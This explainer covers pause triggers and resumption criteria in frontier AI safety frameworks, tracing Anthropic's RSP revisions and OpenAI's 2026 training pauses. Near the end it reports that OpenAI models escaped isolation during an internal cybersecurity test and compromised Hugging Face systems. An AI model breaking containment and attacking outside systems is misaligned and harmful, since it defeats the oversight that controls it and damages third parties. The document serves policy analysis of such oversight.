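# Pause triggers and resumption criteria for frontier AI development

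## What a pause trigger and a resumption criterion consist of

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several have promised to stop part of this work if their models become too dangerous, and some people want a law or treaty to require such stops. A *pause trigger* is a condition stated in advance that, if met, requires a developer to stop named activities. A *resumption criterion* is what the developer must show, and to whom, before restarting those activities.

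Most company promises of this kind appear in a *frontier safety framework*, a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. *Safeguards* are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as security against theft, monitoring, refusals of dangerous requests and alignment training (training a model to behave as its developer intends). Many frameworks set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, surveyed twelve such policies in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

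### Which activity stops

Developers first pre-train a model by running enormous quantities of data through it on thousands of chips, then post-train it to refine it for particular tasks and behaviours. They may then deploy it internally to staff, externally to customers, or both. A large developer does all of this at once with different models, so a statement that it has "paused" can apply to only one of these activities.

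If a pause stops only pre-training, developers can still improve models through post-training. Improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's International AI Safety Report.

A pause that stops only external release may leave the least guarded version of a model in use inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and may let them write to experimental code or launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says that internal models may get less testing than released ones, but notes that outsiders can see too little to be sure. California's Senate Bill 53 covers models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, but does not define that word.

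Some proposals specify the activity to be paused. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses an agreement under which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to end research on frontier capabilities but could keep serving existing models to customers.

### From a vague promise to a checkable rule

Two people with the same facts could disagree indefinitely about whether the condition in "We will pause if risks become unacceptable" has been met. Real clauses come close to this wording. Microsoft promises in its framework, as METR quotes it, to pause if it finds "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate", and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets signatories proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. METR noted in a footnote to the March 2025 edition of its survey that there is no consensus on what level of risk is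 acceptable. The rewrite below uses invented numbers.

A pause trigger needs a quantity to measure. "We will pause if a model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help" at least describes something a tester can try. The result of that capability test is a *leading indicator*, which changes before harm occurs, while a *lagging indicator*, such as an incident count, records harm or failure after it has occurred.

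A trigger also needs a level, such as three or more of ten test networks. The distance between the level at which a trigger fires and the level at which harm is expected is the *safety margin*. If the model may improve between tests, three is a better choice than eight because it leaves a larger margin. A precise level can still be too lenient. xAI's framework makes deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie, so a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would pass.

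The score also depends on who runs the test and how hard they try. METR warns that evaluations can seriously underestimate a model's abilities when testers skip fine-tuning, good prompts or tools, or when trained refusals hide an ability. A developer that tests its own model has little reason to try hard. The rule should therefore name an outside tester and require that the tester get a version of the model that does not refuse.

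Measuring is a different job from judging. Someone will argue that one of the three networks was badly configured and should not count. If the chief executive settles that argument, the outside score is only advice. With a judge named, the sentence reads:

> We will pause when an outside tester, working with a version of the model that does not refuse requests, reports in writing that this version broke into three or more of ten test networks. No one at the company may overrule the finding.

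The words "we will pause" still need a definition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Meta's clause half marks because it clearly committed to halting development but gave too little detail on how development would stop and how Meta would contain the model in the meantime. The rule must therefore list the activities that stop and set a deadline, because "promptly" can stretch to months. It must also require publication, so that outsiders can tell whether a trigger never fired or the company ignored it when it did.

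A developer could follow the wording of this commitment and still avoid a pause by raising the level from three networks to six in the week before the test. *Change control* is the procedure for changing a commitment, including who must approve the change and when the public learns of it.

The resumption criterion is harder to write than the trigger, because the trigger does not simply run backwards. A stopped model keeps its abilities and will get the same score next month. Something else has to have changed, usually the safeguards. A developer might set this out in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but then somebody has to judge the argument. The example uses a plainer test:

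> Within 48 hours of the finding, we will stop training this model and any stronger one, including post-training, and stop all internal use except safety tests. Released models stay in service. The tester will publish the score and the date of the stop within seven days. Work on this model may restart when the same tester has spent thirty days trying to make the safeguarded version attack the networks, has failed every time, and has published that result. A stronger model needs its own test. Changes to this rule require ninety days' public notice and the tester's consent, and do not apply to models already in training.

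Two strangers could now settle most disputes from published documents, but they would need inspectors or computing records to confirm that the training had really stopped. They might also find the rule easy to check but think that ten test networks are the wrong thing to worry about.

### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known call for a pause set a minimum length but no test for resuming. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

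The Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause lacks several parts of a stopping rule. Fortune (2023) pointed out that it did not explain how verification would work. The letter also did not define "more powerful". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, suggested the total computation in a training run as a proxy but gave no figure.

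The letter set demanding safety standards, but meeting them was not a condition for ending the pause. Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wrote that powerful systems should be developed only "once we are confident that their effects will be ...". They named nobody to decide whether a developer had met either standard. A laboratory could have waited six months, written no protocols, and resumed in compliance with the stated term. The institute conceded in the FAQ that the governance work would take longer than six months.

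Its later Statement on Superintelligence, from September 2025, instead sets no duration. It calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. This is a resumption criterion of sorts, but it doesn't specify how to measure consensus or who would judge it. The equivalent in an international agreement is a *relaxation condition*, under which limits on AI loosen or end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a fixed period followed by conditions specified by a new organisation set up at the start.

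### Why bind oneself in advance

Instead of setting triggers and criteria in advance, a developer could promise to do whatever seems best when the time comes. This is *discretion*, the decision-maker's freedom to judge at the time whether and how a rule applies. *Precommitment* means binding oneself now to an action one may later be tempted not to take. The classic argument for precommitment comes from economics and applies even to decision-makers who are neither weak nor dishonest.

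Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, considered a government that wants what its citizens want and understands the effects of its actions. Their simplest example is a flood plain where the best outcome is that nobody builds. Once houses stand there, however, the government's best choice is to build dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government then pays for the flood protection. Each decision is right at the time, but the result is worse than if a law had forbidden the houses.

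The two-period version shows where the loss comes from. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in the two periods, x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions, and S the objective that everyone shares. The public looks ahead, so x₁ depends on π₂ as well as on π₁. A government that chooses π₂ when the second period arrives treats x₁ as settled, and picks the policy at which

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

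A government that could fix π₂ at the outset would also count the effect on the public's earlier decision:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The argument depends entirely on the last term, which is zero only if expectations about later policy do not affect earlier behaviour, or if that behaviour does not affect the outcome. Economists call the gap between the two choices *time inconsistency*, meaning that the plan that is best beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out.

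The parallel with AI is fairly direct, with data centres in place of the houses on the flood plain. If investors expect a developer to release its next model whatever the tests show, they will finance data centres that pay off only if the release happens. If the tests then show that the model is dangerous, the idle data centres are a strong reason to release it anyway. Rivals deciding how fast to move, and legislators deciding whether a statute is necessary, must also guess what the developer will do later.

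*"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) gives a reason for rules that fits developers better, because it doesn't assume a benevolent government. Misguided, greedy or short-sighted people sometimes hold office, and companies change their management too. In Stokey's model, far-sighted and short-sighted governments alternate at random. A simple rule is worthwhile if the short-sighted kind is likely enough, because a well-designed rule restrains that kind a great deal and does little harm under the far-sighted kind.

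*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) examines how to make a commitment hold. A buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth, so he can no longer give in. But the seller can pay the third party to cancel the bet, so the harder the third party is to reach, the stronger the commitment. A pause policy is weak in the same way when the developer's own board can amend it, because the party that wants to be released from the commitment can also grant the release.

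Schelling also describes how a party can quietly escape a commitment by reinterpreting it until the intended action fits. The defence is to leave as little room for judgment as possible and to tie the commitment to visible acts, even harmless ones, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. One of his examples is a 1950 American promise to give more Marshall Plan aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. The agency in charge had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A promise to "slow down" AI development has the same defect if it doesn't state the starting speed.

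### The case for discretion

The best argument against binding rules is that nobody can foresee everything a rule would need to cover. Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, models a shock that hits the economy after workers and firms have set wages, and that no one could have described in the rule. A central bank with discretion can cushion the shock, but one bound to a fixed quantity of money cannot. The better choice depends on whether the added harm from broken expectations under discretion is larger than the added harm from unabsorbed shocks under the fixed rule. Fischer concluded that time inconsistency does not prove rules are better, and saw no virtue in a rule that performs badly merely because it is a rule. Frontier AI changes so fast that the harm from unforeseen events could well be the larger one.

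Fischer also discusses reputation as a substitute for a binding rule. A policymaker who expects to need trust tomorrow may keep a promise today. In the basic model this works only if the policymaker is patient and the game has no final round, since in a known last round there is no future trust to protect. These conditions seem a poor fit for a developer that believes the next model will decide the race.

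A further objection is that outsiders can often observe only a proxy for what matters, and a rule tied to the proxy keeps firing, or not firing, after the two diverge. For example, a trigger that counted only the computation used in pre-training would miss gains from post-training. Stokey treats this as a trade-off between observability and tightness, meaning how closely the measure follows the real target. She reports a result by the economists Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe on a central bank choosing between an exchange rate, which everyone can see, and money growth, which the public can only infer. A bank that can bind itself should use whichever measure tracks inflation more closely, while one that cannot should prefer the exchange rate, even if it tracks inflation somewhat worse. On that reasoning, a developer whose promises are easy to revoke needs crude, public triggers more than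 a well-bound one does.

Few real arrangements are purely one or the other, and Fischer describes a continuum. Britain's Bank Act of 1844 was near the strict end. It capped the banknotes that the Bank of England could issue without gold behind them, though critics objected that it ignored bank deposits, which also served as money. In several later crises the Bank exceeded the limit to keep lending, and Parliament usually passed an act afterwards to indemnify it. Because the limit was a number, everyone could see the breach, and the Bank could not excuse itself, though supporters of discretion can fairly say that the rule failed whenever it mattered. Kydland and Prescott also wanted rules simple enough that any deviation would be obvious. They wanted the rules to change slowly except in emergencies, for instance through a two-year delay before new ones take effect. An emergency exception in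 a pause rule could work the same way, with a named outside body granting each exception and a public record of it.

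## Anthropic's pause commitment and its revisions, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research group GovAI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023, and the company has issued eight further versions. It keeps a changelog, so outsiders can see how the pause commitment has changed over almost three years.

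Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarised the 2023 policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures in place to "keep risks below acceptable levels". This is a pause commitment even without the word "pause", because Anthropic could neither release a model nor keep training it if it became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. The promise did not depend on what other developers did.

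### AI Safety Levels as triggers

"Acceptable levels" is as vague as the clauses quoted earlier from Microsoft and the European Union. Anthropic made it more definite with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards tied to capability thresholds. Anthropic (2026) calls these "if-then" commitments in the post announcing version 3.0. For instance, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model. ASL-2 was the basic set and ASL-3 a stricter one.

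When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to stop work only if the matching safeguards weren't ready, and it could resume once they were. The list of safeguards therefore served as the resumption criterion. This gave Anthropic a reason to build safeguards early, and the company says the incentive worked. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed better classifiers, which scan users' prompts and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It switched on ASL-3 protections for the relevant models in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost.

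The commitment's weakness was at the higher safety levels, ASL-4 and above, which Anthropic deliberately left largely undefined. It hoped to fill in the details once it better understood more capable models, but it had already promised to stop at those levels until it met standards it had not yet written.

### Version 2.0: fewer numbers

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found four lapses, which Anthropic listed on its policy page in October 2024:

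- Staff finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- They replaced the placeholder tasks in a test of autonomy, although an ambiguous passage could have required them to amend the policy first.
- Some tests omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Nobody had designed the tests in one domain to establish the "6x scaling buffer" that the policy called for.

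Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk to anyone, and a three-day delay is indeed trivial. It concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make the policy more flexible. Version 2.0, effective 15 October 2024, added flexibility mostly by removing numbers.

The sixfold buffer was the policy's safety margin. A model had to test far enough below a threshold that a sixfold increase in *effective compute*, the computation used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms, would not carry it across. Under version 2.0, Anthropic was to repeat its full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements, so a reliable sixfold buffer would have covered the whole gap between tests with room to spare. Anthropic replaced the buffer with "informal estimates" of how further scaling would affect a model, saying that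 the science of evaluation could not support confident predictions about the right buffer. That was probably true, but uncertainty about a margin is normally a reason to make it larger, and the new text did not specify a size.

Anthropic also replaced tests specified in advance with an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. In one respect the new approach was stricter, since the company now had to show that a model was safe rather than wait for a test to show that it was dangerous. When the evidence became unclear, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. However, outsiders could no longer look up a test and its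 pass mark and compare them with a result.

Third, the policy had automatically required stronger safeguards once a model reached the threshold for autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that led only to further evaluation and faster preparation. Anthropic had decided that the abilities described in the original threshold did not call for ASL-3. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI systems that can significantly speed up AI research, which later became the most important one in the policy.

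### Two changes in the spring of 2025

Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, arguing that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it said it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The old promise would have required tests for ASL-4 within weeks, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 that May.

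Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and changed a footnote about the ASL-3 Security Standard, which defines the attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer covered a skilled employee acting alone. Anthropic first put the standard into effect that same month.

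Anthropic argued that the biological threat at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's refusals, was more likely than theft to lead to this, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable, though a stolen model posted online would also reach large numbers of people. The episode shows that a developer can avoid a pause by lowering the safeguards a threshold requires, as well as by raising the threshold.

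### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but that saying so with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgment than the company liked. On 24 February, it replaced the whole policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes a table with two sets of safeguards for each capability threshold. The first set is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second is what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its earlier promise to reduce risk to an acceptable level or else stop is now only a recommendation to the industry.

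Anthropic still promised to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap that sets goals for its safety work. But the Roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments", and missing one doesn't trigger a pause in training.

Anthropic's main stated reason was a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The post announcing version 3.0 added that thresholds were far more ambiguous than expected. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a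 long laboratory trial to find out, but its results were also ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

The higher safety levels might also have been impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Governments had not stepped in as Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

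### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The argument that Anthropic broke its commitment rests on the commitment's wording. Anthropic had said that it would not train dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and it withdrew this promise as it approached the thresholds that would have tested it. The competitive pressure it cited was also foreseeable, since a promise to stop regardless of rivals only matters if there are rivals.

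Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Still, it was easy to read the policy as a firm promise to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic gave up that promise because it expected a situation in which one developer pauses and the others carry on without strong safeguards, though it conceded in the new text that this situation "has not yet arisen". As in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, rivals and governments that expect the company to back down have little reason to act on its promise.

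GovAI's first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but its overall judgment was milder. Version 3.0 removed the pause commitment, but Anthropic had not lowered its existing safeguards. GovAI valued the transparency of the Roadmap and the Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. On balance, it thought it "better to be honest about constraints" than to keep commitments that nobody would follow in practice.

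That last point is persuasive only if Anthropic would have broken the commitment, and the record before 2026 is mixed. The company built the ASL-3 safeguards, which is evidence that the threat of having to stop had some effect, but it also adjusted the requirements several times as they came closer to binding.

### The three scenarios that remain

The remaining pause commitment is in Appendix A of the policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors". Two of the appendix's three scenarios can require a delay, and both apply only to *highly capable* models, a term Anthropic ties to the threshold for automated AI research.

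| Scenario | Condition | What Anthropic must do | When a delay ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Produce a "strong argument" that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment as needed | When it has the argument, or no longer believes that it has a "significant lead" |
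| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed | When it has matched them, as far as it can tell |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | No delay required |

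Suppose that Anthropic and one careless rival are both about to build a highly capable model. The first scenario doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't in the lead, and the second doesn't apply because the rival cannot make a strong argument for safety. The appendix therefore doesn't oblige Anthropic to wait. Yet a developer is most tempted to cut corners in a close race with a careless competitor, and that is when the 2023 promise would have mattered most.

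In the first scenario, a delay also uses up the lead that justifies it. If Anthropic is four months ahead and stops for four months, the obligation lapses whether or not anyone has produced the strong argument. The size of the lead therefore limits the length of the pause, and "significant" has no numerical definition.

Every condition in the table also depends on how someone judges the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its "best judgment". Rivals keep their unreleased models secret, so clear evidence about what they will soon build must be rare.

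People inside Anthropic make most of the judgments under the policy. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The chief executive and this officer together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting development plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board. But if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers already create, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report.

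METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. One of METR's criticisms was that a staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Outside reviewers have no power to block Anthropic, and nothing in the policy required it to stop or change course in response to the review.

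### What "double the rate of progress" means

Both delay clauses depend on the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic has defined three times in 2026.

In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the speed at which AI capabilities improve, or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective 2 April, adopts the first meaning and gives an example in a footnote. If developers normally use 3 times as much computation each year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two. Doubling the rate of progress would therefore mean growing 81 times, not 18 times, in a single year.

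The two readings require very different speed-ups. If computation still only triples each year, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need computation for their experiments, so faster thinking alone yields less than proportional gains. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a simple model in which labour and experimental computation matter equally. If computation stays fixed, speeding up algorithmic progress by some factor requires speeding up labour by the square of that factor. She assumed that algorithmic progress must be 2 to 3 times faster, and estimated that this requires a labour speed-up of about 4 to 9 times, or perhaps 10 after several months, once researchers have used up the easier ideas. On the productivity reading, a factor of 2 would have been enough.

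Anthropic called the change mostly a clarification, and the original wording does fit the reading it chose. Version 3.1 also broadened the threshold in two ways. Anthropic would now count it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also count a doubling that it expected but had not yet observed.

Anthropic revised the definition again in version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. Version 3.1 had compared actual progress with the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. In an invented example, the fastest past growth was 9 times a year, growth without AI would by now have slowed to 3 times a year, and AI tools keep it at 9. Two years at the slower rate would give 3 × 3 = 9, so AI has doubled the rate of progress, which would satisfy the first part of the test under version 3.1. Under version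 3.4, progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without significant AI contributions, measured over at least three generations of models. In the example, that would require growth of 81 times a year, far above the actual 9.

Anthropic explained that it wants to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems. Steady progress might continue without speeding up. For the same reason, Anthropic changed the wording of a condition about the trend from "could lead to" greater acceleration to "seems likely to lead to" greater acceleration.

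This definition is sensible for an explosion in capabilities but less so for a loss of oversight. Anthropic warns in the policy that, at this stage, AI systems might be doing much of the research that risk assessments depend on. In the invented example, they could already be doing so without the threshold being met, although a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers part of that danger. Anthropic admitted in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

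### The threshold is met

The August 2026 Risk Report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after the new definition took effect. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the unredacted version, where its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two.

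METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. It is hard to tell whether a trigger set at two has been reached when the best estimate is 1.97 and experts disagree about how to measure it.

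A second METR study, published the same day, found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, interpreted this to mean that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is a real concern for anyone worried about the pace of AI, but the redactions also prevent the public from verifying whether the policy's most important trigger has been met.

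*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic made the announcement in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. In an early November version, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold.

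Both statements can be true, but together they show a gap in the drafting. In version 3.0, the threshold depended on what a model could do. Since version 3.1, the pace of progress across the company can also meet the threshold, while Appendix A still applies to a highly capable model. Whether Anthropic has such a model, or will "imminently" have one, is therefore open to argument. Crossing the threshold does bring some duties. The company's plan includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' alignment, and an outside reviewer must examine any heavily redacted Risk Report, but none of these measures requires a halt. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its finding.

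Anthropic can pause without being obliged to. In version 3.1, it added a sentence to Appendix A saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. By the end of November, it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still described a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

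### How Anthropic changes the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, with no minimum notice, and record the differences in the changelog. Nobody outside the company has to agree, and no rule prevents a change from applying to a model already in training.

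Anthropic has nevertheless strengthened some of the checks. Version 3.2, effective 29 April 2026, gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. But Anthropic need only consult the trustees about rewriting the threshold that the reviewer examines. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has also had to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report, at least in general terms. The same version requires that at least 200 employees receive the fully unredacted report, where previously all staff with regular clearance had to receive it. Anthropic attributed this reduction to the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth.

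Some revisions are hard to classify as tighter or looser. Version 3.0 set a threshold for models that could "significantly help" well-supported teams make biological or chemical weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In version 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed this to models that can replace scarce world-class specialists in making weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The model now has to do more for the threshold to apply, but the weapon can be less destructive. Determining whether the change moved a particular model across the threshold would require Anthropic's test results under both definitions.

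Anthropic issued versions 3.0 to 3.4 in under five months and has issued no new version since. When it updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, three weeks after announcing that it had met the research threshold, it still listed version 3.4 as current.

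## OpenAI's training pause and restart in summer 2026

OpenAI paused part of its training without any agreement with its rivals, about five months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. It restarted the largest affected training run on 28 August 2026. OpenAI had published its pause rule long before and announced most of its steps as it took them, so outsiders can compare the rule with what the company did.

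### What the Preparedness Framework requires

OpenAI first published its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The concern in each is severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

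In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, for instance by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI may keep developing such a model but must secure it against theft. The company must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model externally, and against misalignment before using it internally at large scale.

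A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. At this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

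This is a pause trigger that applies whether or not OpenAI is ahead of its rivals, but its wording is ambiguous. Specifying a standard could mean only writing it down. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while it develops a Critical model, but it doesn't state how much risk may remain. It also doesn't define "further development", which could mean work on one model, on its successors or on everything in the company. The appendix of example safeguards covers only High, so there was no public Critical standard that could end a halt. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

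The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee appoints the panel's members, makes the final decision and can act without the panel. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so nobody outside the company has to agree to them.

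The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. The duty to announce the change is useful, but if the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguards would meet the requirement to be more protective. OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its announcements that August and September.

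### From the July incident to the release of Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them during an internal cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts. According to Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI traced it to its own models four days later.

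The first stop therefore came after harm had already happened at another company. The Preparedness Framework does not make an incident a pause trigger. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards aren't working, it promises only to check the evidence and review the safeguards.

OpenAI paused several kinds of work for different lengths of time. It described these pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, and *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. Astra was a model OpenAI had not yet released. Two of the entries below concern reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

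| Work that stopped | Why | When it restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The July incident | Case by case, with a limited way to execute code available fairly quickly |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | To secure the training environments and extend monitoring after the incident | After two weeks |
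| Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical | As each workload met the controls; many had not by 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | To gather more evidence about the safeguards and the models' behaviour | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | No separate reason given | Still on hold on 1 September |

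OpenAI has not given exact dates for the two-week pause. On 18 August, it attributed the overall slowdown to the July incident, the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company presented its new measures as part of a wider tightening of standards, not simply as a reaction to the breach. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

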